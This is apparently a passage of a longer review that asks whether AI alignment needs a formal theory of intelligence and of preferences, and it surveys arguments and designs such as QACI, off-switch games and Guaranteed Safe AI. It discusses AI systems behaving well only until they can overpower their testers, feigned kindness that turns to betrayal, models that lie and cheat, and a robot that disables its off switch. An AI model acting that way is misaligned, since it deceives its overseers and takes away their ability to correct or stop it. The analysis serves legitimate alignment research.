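The best-known version of this argument is a 2018 dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It is set in a world where people have aircraft but haven't discovered calculus or Newton's mechanics. An engineer wants to point a spaceplane at the Moon and steer on the way. A mathematician replies that nobody knows what path leads there, and that steering fins may stop working at great heights. The mathematician is studying how to fire an imaginary cannonball so that it circles an airless Earth forever. The engineer doesn't see the point, because no spacecraft will be launched from a cannon.

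With Newton's mechanics, one line is enough to calculate the speed a cannonball needs to circle the Earth just above the ground. Gravitational acceleration, *g*, must equal the acceleration that circular motion requires, which is *v*²/*R* for speed *v* and Earth's radius *R*. The speed is therefore √(*gR*) = √(9.8 × 6,370,000), or about 7,900 metres per second. People who cannot do this calculation are not ready to plan a Moon landing, even though it is not a rocket design. In Yudkowsky's analogy, the cannonball problem stands for MIRI's work on idealised agents, such as how a system could build a successor that keeps its goals.

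Yudkowsky wants an account of why a simplified version of a system should work, precise enough that other people can find its flaws. He does not ask for a proof that a real system will be safe. His mathematician would give a design about an 85 per cent chance of working if it is thoroughly understood and conditions are good, and almost no chance if it only sounds plausible.

An earlier version of the rocket analogy, from the Future of Life Institute, separates three jobs: reaching escape velocity, choosing a landing site, and steering the rocket there. Only steering corresponds to the claim that alignment requires a formal model of intelligence. The claim that alignment requires a formal ranking of preferences is about choosing the landing site, and even a perfect theory of steering would not help with that choice.

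### Three other versions

Nate Soares defends the second step with an analogy in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*. A country considering Bob for dictator first makes him mock dictator of a town. He behaves well, but the townspeople could still beat him up or remove him, so the test is weak evidence of what he would do with an army. Soares argues that an AI system in a laboratory is in the same position until it can really overpower its testers. The testers could fake that opportunity, but they would need a theory of how the system thinks to know whether the fake put it in the same state of mind as a real one would.

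Soares doesn't think a theory would be enough, because it might fail the first time it mattered. His example is Newton's mechanics, which underestimates momentum by a factor of 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²), where *v* is the object's speed and *c* is the speed of light. The error is about one part in three billion at the cannonball's speed, but at nine-tenths of the speed of light Newton's figure is too low by a factor of 2.3. Small anomalies, such as an oddity in Mercury's orbit, were the only signs that the theory could fail.

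Soares also expects a science of minds to make AI more capable before it makes AI safer, because engineers who understand how a system works will see how to improve it. He therefore treats the need for theory mainly as a reason not to build AI, and in 2023 he recommended stopping development and looking for other routes to a good future, such as uploading human minds.

The strictest version of the argument treats general intelligence as all or nothing. A mind either has an algorithm that can form new concepts and plan with them in any field, or it has only a large stock of ready-made skills. Supporters compare general intelligence to Turing completeness, a property that a machine either has or lacks and that lets it run any program. A system with the algorithm could invent new ways of thinking, so tools built to detect or suppress its old ones would stop working.

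The case for such a threshold is weak. Ordinary computers passed the Turing-completeness threshold decades ago, and combining them with general planning methods did not produce a sudden leap. A smooth change can also look like a threshold. The sum 1 + *r* + *r*² + … is 2 when *r* is 0.5, 10 when *r* is 0.9 and 100 when *r* is 0.99, and it grows without bound when *r* is 1. Someone who saw only the totals might think that something new had been added near the end. But the second step can still hold without a threshold, because a smooth change can also take developers by surprise.

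Mitchell, in Quanta Magazine, questions the idea of intelligence behind the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. The thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a superintelligent machine's only goal might be to make paper clips. Mitchell says nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea of a pure intelligence into which someone can insert goals. In people, intelligence is bound up with values, a sense of self and a culture, and she expects a machine's goals to develop through its own upbringing. She argues that researchers cannot even define the alignment problem until they know how separable intelligence is from values, self and culture.

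If she is right about upbringing, her conclusion is less secure, because parents raise children with decent values without any theory of intelligence, and developers might do something similar with AI.

| Version | What designers need first | Does it have to be formal? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yudkowsky | A rigorous account of why a simplified design would work | Mathematical where possible, but not a proof about the real system |
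| Soares | A science that predicts how a mind will behave in new conditions | Precise enough to make predictions |
| All or nothing | A way to detect general intelligence and aim it precisely | Not necessarily |
| Mitchell | A broad scientific theory of intelligence | No |

None of them depends on a necessity proof like Williams's.

### Rockets and steam engines

Theory has sometimes come before building and sometimes after. Newton published his laws of motion in 1687, 270 years before the first satellite. But Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of a mine in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published his theory of heat engines in 1824. A comment on *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* adds the example of the Wright brothers, who began with the published aerodynamics, found much of it wrong, and collected their own data with gliders. The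 commenter says they solved the problem of control quickly once they had a glider good enough to practise on.

Steam engineers had two advantages. When a boiler burst, it killed people nearby, but other engineers could examine the wreck and build a stronger one. Also, a boiler that held its pressure in the workshop would usually hold it at the mine.

Engineers can often manage without a complete theory if they can either survive a failure and try again or learn from small versions how large ones will behave. Rocket builders have Newton's mechanics but still learn from explosions. *The Rocket Alignment Problem, Part 2* (Zvi, 2023) describes a SpaceX launch that failed to reach orbit. It damaged property but apparently hurt nobody, and the company would have to repair the launch pad and try again. When a failure would be unsurvivable, engineers can test a small version first, provided its behaviour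 carries over to the large one. The argument for theory is strongest when engineers can do neither.

Apollo 11 landed people on the Moon on the first attempt, but only after Apollo 10 rehearsed the descent to within about 15 kilometres of the surface. NASA could trust much of that rehearsal because it knew the same laws of motion would apply the rest of the way down. This supports Soares's point about Bob, since engineers can use a theory to judge which tests are good substitutes for the real thing.

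Critics of the first-attempt argument reply that developers can pause a system's training while it is still weaker than people, examine what it has learned, and correct it. That would make early mistakes survivable. But the corrections might not last once the system was stronger, which is the concern in the second step of the argument.

### Aligning systems built by known methods

In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued against waiting for a theory. He asked what would happen if engineers matched human abilities by scaling up existing methods, without any new idea about how intelligence works. He called this "prosaic" AI and put its probability above 10 per cent, because learning algorithms with plenty of data and computing power had done surprisingly well compared with approaches that required an understanding of thought.

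In that case engineers would have a powerful system but no theory, and building it would not have taught them how to align it. Christiano concluded that researchers should study how to align such systems and could start immediately because the basic methods already existed.

Christiano argues that not knowing the details of future designs is a weaker objection than it seems. Suppose researchers work on the most likely design, which has probability *p*. Their work is useful with probability *p*, so knowing the right design in advance would make them at most 1/*p* times as productive. If *p* is one-half, knowing would at most double the value of an hour's work.

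He also answered those at MIRI who thought that aligning such systems was probably infeasible without a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Showing that a problem has no solution means ruling out every possible solution, and he thought no existing argument came close to doing that. If the pessimists were right, he added, working on the problem should reveal why, and strong evidence that they were right might persuade developers to coordinate or change their approach.

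Christiano thought that nobody knew how to use reinforcement learning to carry out human wishes rather than maximise some easily measured signal. He worried about automated companies that pursued profit so effectively that neither their shareholders nor the law could control them. His argument is therefore about what researchers should work on, and does not show that alignment is possible without a theory.

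MIRI was less committed to waiting than this dispute suggests. Taylor (2016) set out eight areas of research on aligning advanced machine-learning systems, but insisted that solutions must also work for systems much more capable than those of the time. In the long term, that rules out any solution that depends on a system not knowing something it could discover. For example, it rules out relying on an assistant to leave its off switch alone only because it doesn't know where the switch is.

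### Momentum or fitness

People also disagree about whether anyone could produce the theory. According to *Something like realism about rationality*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018. He contrasted momentum with evolutionary fitness. Momentum is mass times velocity in Newton's mechanics, and physicists can prove theorems about it. Fitness is just as important in biology, but nobody can write a simple equation for it, because it depends on nearly everything about an organism and its surroundings.

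A realist thinks intelligence is more like momentum, but Ngo thought it was more like fitness because it is so messy in humans, animals and neural networks. He did not accept AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, as evidence for realism. AIXI works by brute force, and he thought calling it a simple theory of intelligence was like calling physics a simple theory of biology.

Even if Ngo was right, alignment might still need a theory, in which case alignment would be out of reach. Or people might manage without one, as animal breeders did for thousands of years before genetics. Participants often treat whether a theory is possible and whether alignment needs one as the same question, and *Something like realism about rationality* notes that they disagree even about what their disagreement is.

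Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, defends the search for a theory of agents that relies on mathematics and philosophy instead of experiments. He cites the precedent of Turing's theory of computation, which preceded the first general-purpose electronic computer. Altair believes Turing was trying to understand computation in order to build better computers. Commenters objected that Turing was solving a problem in pure mathematics, but the theory came before the machines whatever his motive.

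One commenter replied that computation may be a rare case of an idea with a neat theory, and that most elegant mathematics never describes anything in the world, but people remember the exceptions. The commenter also argued that a theory of agency should already make testable predictions about people and language models. Altair agreed that the theory should eventually do so, but said that after more than three years he did not yet have one to test. Another commenter offered a partial success. He had used ideas related to AIXI to predict that language models would be reasonably good at predicting the output of randomly chosen programs, and he said they apparently are.

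Ngo has since changed his mind. In AXRP's *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), he said that people do not understand what general intelligence is, though humans seem to have something special that explains their range of abilities. In autumn 2025 he commented on Altair's post that his position had changed "dramatically" and was now very close to the realism he had described in 2018. He thinks researchers should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics. But he also endorsed a list of exemplary contributions to the study of thinking that includes Darwin's work on evolution alongside Turing's on computation. Darwin's theory was not mathematical, so Ngo's new view may still not require a formal model.

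### Settling for almost always

Some of the demand for a theory comes from wanting a guarantee of alignment. Minai (2025) argues in *Bounded Alignment* that no such guarantee is possible, because perfect alignment is impossible in principle. Minai thinks an agent, even a robot waiter, needs autonomy, creativity, its own goals and lifelong learning to be useful in the real world. These qualities would also let it deceive, disobey and do harm, and years of learning might erode its initial good behaviour.

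He therefore proposes a lower standard, bounded alignment, which requires the agent's behaviour to be "almost always acceptable – though not necessarily optimal – for almost all humans" it affects. We expect roughly the same of well-behaved people and trained animals.

Minai moves too quickly from what an agent can do to what it will do. A waiter who is able to poison the soup may never do it. But his argument does show that engineers cannot make a useful agent safe by removing every ability to do harm. The agent's values may also drift, which is a good reason to doubt a permanent guarantee of safety.

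His standard works for people and animals largely because others can survive their lapses. Suppose an AI system had a 1 per cent chance each year of doing something catastrophic and irreversible. Its behaviour would almost always be acceptable, but the chance of a century without catastrophe would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

Minai says that even bounded alignment will require a deeper understanding of general intelligence, and he wants researchers to seek that understanding by studying animals, especially humans, rather than computational formalisms. He therefore rejects the guarantee but keeps a version of the claim that theory must come before building, close to Mitchell's.

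### Why present models may mislead

Language models that mostly behave well seem to support Christiano's approach. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes (2025) accepts that their behavior is some evidence about those models but argues that later designs will probably be different.

His reason is that language models get most of their abilities by imitation. In pretraining, a model learns to predict human writing, which directly makes it produce similar writing. People do not learn from one another this way. Someone who sees a stranger queue for ice cream learns that queuing leads to ice cream, but joins the queue only if he wants some. A language model copies without needing to want anything, so it picks up human habits, including kindness, along with human skills.

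Byrnes estimates that 99 per cent of competence comes from imitation. In an example he admits is partly made up, a model's chance of producing a difficult proof is 10⁻⁵⁰ before training, 0.1 per cent after pretraining, 1 per cent after training on human or AI feedback, and 30 per cent after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Measured in factors of ten, pretraining supplies 47 of the 49.5, or about 95 per cent of the improvement. Measured in percentage points, however, nearly all the improvement comes after pretraining. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how competence is measured.

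Feedback on answers cannot separate real kindness from a convincing act. Suppose that after pretraining, 60 per cent of a model's behaviour is sincerely nice, 1 per cent is nice only until it gets a chance to betray someone, and 39 per cent is grumpy or incoherent. If raters eliminate the grumpy and incoherent behaviour, the other shares become 98.4 and 1.6 per cent, but the ratio of sincere to treacherous behaviour is still 60 to 1. Byrnes thinks human writing keeps this ratio favourable. He expects it to worsen as developers reward models for succeeding by any available means, and he cites users' reports that newer reasoning models lie and cheat more.

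Byrnes expects the most capable future systems to learn more as brains do and to get all their motives from rewards. Such a system would not start out with any imitated kindness, and would treat people as one more mechanism to exploit. To prevent this, engineers would need to write a reward function that made kindness attractive in itself, as it is to most people. Byrnes says nobody yet knows how, although he is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky about the chances of success.

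His argument gives a specific mechanism for the second step, which is that the later system would lack whatever produced the good behaviour. It also depends on a forecast about future designs, which may be wrong. The knowledge he describes as missing, how rewards produce social motives, is much narrower than a theory of intelligence.

### What would change their minds

The main disagreement is about the second step. If methods designed for weak systems repeatedly predicted the behavior of much stronger ones, including systems that learned mostly from rewards, Byrnes would have less reason to expect such methods to fail on stronger systems. Soares would be harder to persuade, because he could still say that none of those systems had a real opportunity to seize power.

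The case for putting theory first would be stronger if a method worked at several levels of ability and then failed without warning at the next. A proof that no method can align some broad class of trained systems would weaken Christiano's approach more than such a failure would. He wrote in 2016 that very strong evidence of intractability ought to change researchers' priorities.

The best evidence for realism about rationality would be a compact theory of agency that predicted something surprising about people or language models before anyone had measured it. If decades of work produced only theories of idealised agents, Ngo's 2018 position would look better than his current one.

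The fourth step is the weakest. Even if engineers must predict how a powerful system will behave, they might do so with a limited theory of how training shapes motives, or with tools for reading a network's internal states. Defending the theory claim requires explaining why these could never be enough, and nobody has yet done so.

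## Formal designs that try to supply both parts

One way to find out what alignment requires is to write down a full design for an aligned system and see which parts are missing. A few researchers have tried this, and some assume resources that no engineer has, such as unlimited computing power, so that they can deal with the problems of principle first.

### Synthesising one person's preferences

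Armstrong's 2019 agenda starts from his theorem with Mindermann that behaviour alone cannot reveal a person's reward function. He therefore looks for preferences in the mental models that people use to compare situations. When someone thinks that she would rather be rich than poor, she imagines two situations that differ only in her wealth. Armstrong calls this a partial preference and gives it a weight for how strongly she holds it. He admits that he is choosing to treat these comparisons as her real preferences, and that no fact about the world requires this choice.

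She has few such comparisons in mind at any moment, so the system must also predict how she would answer short hypothetical questions. They have to be short because a long, persuasive story could give her a preference that she did not have before. The system then combines her partial preferences into one utility function, *U_H*. Armstrong's first method was a weighted sum:

*U_H* = Σ *wᵢ* × *Uᵢ*

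Here *Uᵢ* scores every possible world by partial preference *i* alone, and *wᵢ* is the weight of that preference. Meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences, can raise or lower the weights. For example, if a person wants to be more generous, her generous impulses get more weight.

In *toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences*, Armstrong reports that the sum fails. Suppose the commuter prefers cycling to the bus, the bus to driving, and the bus to walking, all equally strongly. Each preference adds half a point to the better option and takes half a point from the worse one. Cycling gains half a point once, while the bus gains it twice and loses it once, so both score 0.5. *U_H* is then indifferent between cycling and the bus, although she compared them directly and preferred cycling.

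He replaced the sum with an "energy-minimising" formula. A simple version chooses the utilities whose gaps are closest to the stated weights. It gives cycling 1, the bus 0, and driving and walking −1, which fits all three comparisons. If her preferences were circular and equally strong, the rule would give the options equal utilities.

*Full toy model for preference learning* applies the method to an imaginary robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes from a conveyor belt into bins. The robot prefers that an egg not move further along the belt, but it has no preference between an egg on the belt and an egg on the floor. Armstrong fills such gaps by giving the belt squares and the floor the same average value. If that average is 0 and the belt has four squares with a gap of 1 between their values, the squares get 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. An egg on the first square is then worth more than an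 egg on the floor, a preference the robot never had. Armstrong solves this by giving the robot a meta-preference that only the bins should matter, which a real person may not have.

Armstrong knows that people do not have utility functions, but he wants one because it is more likely than other kinds of preference to stay stable when a system modifies itself, and it is easy to transfer between agents. If the commuter wants to date someone only because she wrongly thinks it will make her happy, *U_H* includes her wish to be happy but not her wish for the date. *U_H* is not a moral ideal, so it would also include her cruelty if she is cruel.

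A separate AI would choose the actions that maximise *U_H*, so the agenda includes an ordering and a model of human minds but no theory of artificial ones. The main unsolved step is finding the partial preferences in a brain and working out what their symbols refer to. Armstrong suggests checking which internal variables predict which external facts. For example, a variable that rises and falls with someone's bank balance might represent being rich. This method works best in ordinary life. One reader asked how it would extend a preference for happy conscious minds to an arbitrary physical system, and Armstrong agreed that machine learning could not yet do this.

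In 2019 Armstrong gave his approach at least a 10 per cent chance of leading to a safe AI and a 95 per cent chance of producing ideas useful to other methods. By September 2022 he was working on the extension problem itself. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) describes his attempts to extend a system's concepts sensibly to new cases, such as a picture of an unfamiliar combination of sausage and bread.

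### MetaEthical AI

June Ku's MetaEthical AI also examines the brain's internal processes, but it covers many people. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* assumes unlimited computation and a complete causal model of the world, including every adult human brain. For each brain, the AI looks for a decision algorithm, which is a program with beliefs and preferences. The algorithm's structure must match the causal processes in the brain, and it must describe the person's behaviour compactly. Ku also favours algorithms that are coherent and rational, the assumption about the planner that Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem requires.

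To find someone's rational values, the AI calculates how the brain would respond to every possible input. Even 300 yes-or-no signals have 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. Ku has written the theory as a program, but no computer could run it on a real brain.

The AI then combines everyone's values with a social welfare function, which *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* compares to choosing a centre of gravity. A reader pointed out that the function ranked outcomes but gave them no utilities, so it could not choose between a middling outcome and a coin toss between the best and the worst. Ku agreed and planned to make people's utility functions cover lotteries, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's do.

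The second gap is that the compromise depends on how the AI divides the world into outcomes. In the example of the three housemates, whose majority votes go round in a circle, let the distance between two rankings be the number of pairs they order differently. Ana's, Ben's and Chloe's rankings are then equally central, because each is a total of four pairs away from the other two. If the AI counts driving the red car and driving the blue car as separate outcomes, although nobody cares which car they take, Ana's and Chloe's totals rise to seven but Ben's rises only to six. Ben's ranking then wins and they take the bus, even though nobody's wishes have changed. Ku replied that the first version takes the division into outcomes as given.

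A fixed theory of ethics may also be wrong. In *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong*, Ku suggests checking whether the programmed theory matches what people mean by "ought". Ku would rather risk an error in the theory than trust any individual's morality, since even the most virtuous people in history look flawed in hindsight.

### Kosoy's measure of goal-directedness

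The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy is trying to build a mathematical theory of learning agents. One of her definitions could supply both a model of intelligence and a preference ordering, because it measures how intelligently a policy pursues a goal and can also identify that goal.

Suppose an observer explains a policy *π* by giving the agent some starting beliefs *ζ* and a utility function *U*. The explanation's score is

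*g* = min *C(π′)* − *D(ζ₀‖ζ)* − *C(U)*.

*C* measures complexity in bits. The first term is the length of the simplest policy *π′* that achieves at least as much expected utility as the agent. *D(ζ₀‖ζ)* measures how far the agent's beliefs depart from a default set *ζ₀*, and *C(U)* is the complexity of the goal. The agent's goal-directed intelligence is the highest score any explanation reaches. A policy therefore counts as intelligent if a short description of its beliefs and goal accounts for success that no short program could match.

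Legg and Hutter's measure fixes the rewards in advance, whereas this one searches for them. An observer could use it to infer what a user wants by taking the *U* from the highest-scoring explanation. Suppose the commuter's own habits take 600 bits to describe, and the simplest policy that gets her to work just as cheaply and punctually takes 500.

| What the observer supposes she wants | Bits for beliefs | Bits for the goal | Simplest policy that does as well | Score |
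| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To get to work cheaply and on time | 10 | 40 | 500 | 450 |
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| To do exactly what she does | 0 | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| To get to work expensively and late | 10 | 42 | 5 | −47 |

The last three rows correspond to the explanations that Armstrong and Mindermann could not rule out by simplicity. If she wants nothing, or the opposite of what she achieves, then staying in bed serves her goal at least as well as what she does, and that policy is very short. If she wants only to do what she does, the goal is as complicated as the behaviour it explains. The belief term also rules out explaining her routine by supposing she is certain that any change would be disastrous, because *D* is infinite for beliefs that give zero probability to something the default beliefs allow.

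This does not contradict the theorem, because the measure includes an assumption about her planner, namely that her goal is whatever she pursues more effectively than a simple program could. If she wants to cycle but oversleeps four days in five, the short policy "cycle every day" achieves that goal better than she does, so cycling gets a low score. A goal that includes lying in bed may get a higher score, and an assistant that maximised that goal would let her sleep.

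An observer using the measure would also have to pick out the user from all the other processes in the world and estimate complexities that no program can calculate exactly. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) offers a different measure, based on the maximal causal entropy model of human choice. The paper gives algorithms for computing this measure and reports small experiments with them. An observer can use it to test a known utility function or search a given set of them.

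### Asking a hypothetical person

In outline, Tamsin Leake's design, QACI ("question-answer counterfactual interval"), has a person find a file containing a question, spend some time thinking, and save an answer in a second file. The machine's goal depends on what the person would have written if the first file had contained a different question. The design does not try to read anyone's preferences from behaviour or from the brain.

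*a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* defines this by "carving" a possible world into the file and everything else. In simplified notation, the answer to a new question *q′* is

*r′* = Read(Run(Insert(*q′*, *rest*))).

Insert replaces the old question with the new one and leaves the rest of the world unchanged. Run works out what happens next, and Read extracts the answer file. The calculation covers many possible worlds and many ways of dividing each one up. The answers would determine the AI's goal, for instance by supplying a function that scores outcomes, and the AI would take the action with the best expected score.

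Finding the file in a mathematical description of the universe is difficult. Most ways of extracting it return garbage, and the sketch relies on the hope that the correct ones will have enough weight for their answer to stand out. Suppose the correct ones have 1 per cent of the total weight. If the other 99 per cent is spread evenly over a billion different garbage answers, each gets about a billionth, and the true answer easily has the most weight. But if one simple mistake, such as always reading a blank file, has 2 per cent, the blank file is chosen instead. The sketch therefore depends on errors being spread across many different answers, and nobody has shown that they are.

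QACI has no model of human intelligence. It also leaves open how to build an AI that can pursue any goal stated in mathematics. In *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, Leake and Persson believe they have filled in most of the critical details of the goal itself. *the qaci alignment plan table of contents* lists further work on locating the files and on how such an AI would run over time.

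A comment on *Orthogonal's formal goal alignment theory of change* argues that a file is easier to define than almost anything else a machine might value. Even "make diamonds" requires a definition of diamonds that still works if our physics turns out to be wrong. The drawback is that the person who answers the questions decides what the machine values. The commenter accepts this, but Ku rejects this kind of trust in one person's morality.

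### Leaving the goal uncertain

Designers can also build a machine that treats the goal as unknown. In an assistance game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others introduced in 2016, a human and a robot share one reward function, but only the human knows it. The robot has to learn about it from the human's actions.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, ask whether such a robot would let her switch it off. The robot can act at once, which gives her a utility of *U*, or switch itself off, which gives her 0. It can also propose the action and wait for her either to allow it or to press the switch. The robot does not know *U*. Its incentive to wait is

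Δ = E[*π(U)* × *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0),

where E means the expected value and *π(U)* is the probability that she allows an action worth *U* to her. The first term is the value of waiting. The second is the value of acting at once or switching off, whichever is better.

Suppose a phone assistant is about to cancel the commuter's dental appointment so she can attend a meeting. Cancelling is worth 10 to her if she cares more about the meeting and −10 if she cares more about her teeth.

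| Assistant's confidence that cancelling is right | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting if she never errs | Value of waiting if she errs 10% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

If she never makes mistakes, waiting is at least as good as acting in every row, because she blocks the action only when it would harm her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds for any belief the robot might have, and that waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could either help or harm her.

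The last column shows how much the assistant's deference depends on her rationality. The assistant that is 95 per cent confident gets 8.5 from waiting and 9 from acting, so it bypasses her. It is wrong 5 per cent of the time if it acts at once, whereas she is wrong 10 per cent of the time. In this example, the assistant defers only if it thinks she makes fewer mistakes than it does. If it is certain, it defers only to someone who never errs.

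Sometimes a machine should not defer. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. But a machine that wrongly treats an adult as a toddler will also deny her an off switch.

They also study a person whose choices follow a form of the Boltzmann model, which makes serious mistakes rarer than trivial ones. In this model, if the commuter has a 12 per cent chance of error when 10 points are at stake, she has about a 1 in 20,000 chance when 50 are. An assistant that is 95 per cent confident would then act alone in the first case and wait in the second. This is reassuring only if real people make fewer mistakes when the stakes are high, and they might not in an unfamiliar, confusing emergency.

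Making the robot as uncertain as possible does not solve this. Suppose the evidence justifies 95 per cent confidence, but the assistant is programmed to have only 60. It now waits even for someone who errs 10 per cent of the time, and she gets 8.5 on average instead of the 9 she would have got if it had acted at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the loss grows when the robot has more actions to choose from. Their model also assumes that the robot can learn about *U* only from whether she presses the switch. If the robot had another source of information, it might disable the switch, study that source, and then decide for itself.

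*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) recast the game so that chance first decides how much the robot's action is worth. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) describes that version as rigorous but artificial, and instead models the robot and the human as players whose moves carry information. It also covers cases where the human has limited rationality or cannot compare some options. In the original game, by contrast, the human has a complete ranking of the options, although nobody has to write it down.

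### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes guaranteeing safety by checking a system's effects on the world, which can work even if nobody can interpret how the system thinks. The approach has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs would affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier provides a proof that the system meets the specification within the world model, or at least an upper limit on the probability that it fails.

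The specification does not have to rank everything people care about. Dalrymple and colleagues put specifications on a scale from 0 to 7, and only level 7 encodes everything humans might want in every context. Some of their examples need far less, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. They require that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely, so that there is nothing further to optimise, which rules out an unbounded utility function. Some ordering may still be useful. Their specification for a self-driving car is a "rulebook" that ranks some rules above others but need not rank every pair.

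The world model is harder to keep simple, because it often has to include people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both easy to understand and highly accurate, and they say that such a model would itself be a general AI. They propose listing a set of things that people might do and requiring the system to be safe in every case. They cite work by Kosoy among the mathematical tools for this.

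Suppose a pedestrian might stop, walk or run. A car that is safe in all three cases needs no estimate of which is most likely, and no theory of what the pedestrian wants. But if the car must be safe against everything physically possible, it can never move, because the pedestrian might leap in front of it at any moment. Someone still has to decide which behaviour to leave out, so the design needs a modest model of people.

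A guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the world model. If the model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most *ε*, a specification that the system provably meets for *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. With *ε* at one in 10,000, this lower bound is 90 per cent for 1,000 steps but only 37 per cent for 10,000.

For a general assistant, the specification also becomes a serious problem. To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, engineers would need a definition of harm and a model of what happens to people who follow the advice. They could instead require that it never give advice it believes to be harmful, but they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. A measurable substitute for harm may stop tracking real harm once a capable system optimises against it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could help to write and criticise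 specifications, but nobody had achieved their more ambitious examples when they wrote.

### What the designs imply about necessity

| Design | Model of intelligence | What replaces a written ranking, or supplies one | Main unsolved step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Armstrong's synthesis | An account of human mental models | A utility function built from partial preferences | Finding and interpreting those preferences in a brain |
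| MetaEthical AI | A decision algorithm matched to each brain | A compromise between people's rational values | Obtaining the brain models and the computing power |
| Kosoy's measure | A score for pursuing goals effectively | The utility function with the highest score | Computing the score and distinguishing failures from goals |
| QACI | None for the person; a powerful AI assumed | Answers to hypothetical questions | Locating the files and building the AI |
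| Assistance games | An account of how reliably the person chooses | A reward function that only the person knows | Modelling realistic mistakes |
| Guaranteed Safe AI | None required | A specification of acceptable effects | Specifying harm and modelling people |

None of the first four designs has led to a working system, so they don't yet show that a formal model and a formal ranking are enough for alignment, even together. Armstrong had changed direction by 2022, and it is unclear how much work on the other three continued in 2025 and 2026.

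The designs also differ in what they formally model. Armstrong and Ku need a theory of human minds, Kosoy wants a theory of agents in general, and Leake needs a mathematical description of the world in which a file can be found. If one particular theory were necessary, at least two of these designs would be unworkable, and nobody has shown that. The weak form of the inference claim holds for all of them, because each adds an assumption about which facts about a person count as her wishes. In QACI, the assumption is that what she writes after thinking is worth obeying.

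These designs give less support to the claim that alignment requires a formal ranking of preferences. Assistance games presuppose a ranking, but designers do not have to know it before they build the machine. Guaranteed Safe AI does not presuppose a complete ranking, and one of its co-authors, Zhi-Xuan, rejects utility functions as an adequate account of human values.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that developers of very capable systems will need explicit models of the world, because tests cannot give enough assurance. They note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that failures fell below 0.4 per cent per decade once engineers had a deeper theory. They add that if nobody can model the world well enough to guarantee a specification, presumably nobody can guarantee it by any method. That is plausible for a guarantee, but a system might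 behave well without anyone being able to prove it. Their argument also supports a different theory from the one Soares wants. The bridge engineers needed a theory of loads and materials, and the equivalent here is a theory of the effects of the system's actions, which might not include how it thinks.

Williams would object that every such guarantee fails when the world departs from the model, and that this is when alignment matters most. Dalrymple and colleagues partly answer this in their design for a self-driving car. Monitors check during the journey whether the model's assumptions still hold, and if they don't, a backup system takes over with fewer safety rules and weaker assumptions about its surroundings. This works only if the monitors detect the new situation and a safe fallback exists. A car can usually pull over, but a system that manages a power grid or a company may have no safe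 fallback.

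## What trained and deployed models show

Companies have built and released many language models without using any of these designs, and the behaviour of those models is also evidence. Some of it comes from experiments, in which researchers change one thing, such as the training method or the wording of a question, and keep everything else the same. An experiment can show what caused a difference, but only in situations that someone thought of in advance. Reports about systems in use also cover situations that nobody planned for, which is where Williams expects failures, but so many things vary at once that the cause of a failure is often unclear.

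### How comparisons become scores

Once a language model has learned to predict human writing, developers train it on people's comparisons of its answers. This requires a formula that connects a rater's choices to a reward. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) sets out the standard one, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer *y* to answer *y′* is

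*P(y ≻ y′)* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*r(y)* − *r(y′)*))).

Here *r(y)* is the reward for answer *y*. This is the Boltzmann formula with two options and *β* set to 1.

Suppose a commuter asks her phone assistant how to get to work, and three answers, A, B and C, have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. A rater prefers A to B with probability 1/(1 + *e*⁻¹), or 73 per cent, and B to C with the same probability. The rewards of A and C differ by 2, so the rater prefers A to C with probability 1/(1 + *e*⁻²), or 88 per cent.

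In training, engineers run this calculation backwards. They start from the recorded choices and adjust a second network, the reward model, until its scores make those choices as probable as possible. They then train the language model to produce text that scores highly, with a penalty for straying too far from how it wrote before. A popular alternative, direct preference optimisation, uses the same formula without a separate reward model.

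The formula therefore contains small versions of both a formal ranking of preferences and a formal model of intelligence. It gives every answer a score, which implies a complete and transitive ranking. Its planner, or model of how people choose, assumes that raters make mistakes at random and make fewer when the gap in reward is larger. Developers rely on this crude model of a person even when they have no theory of intelligence.

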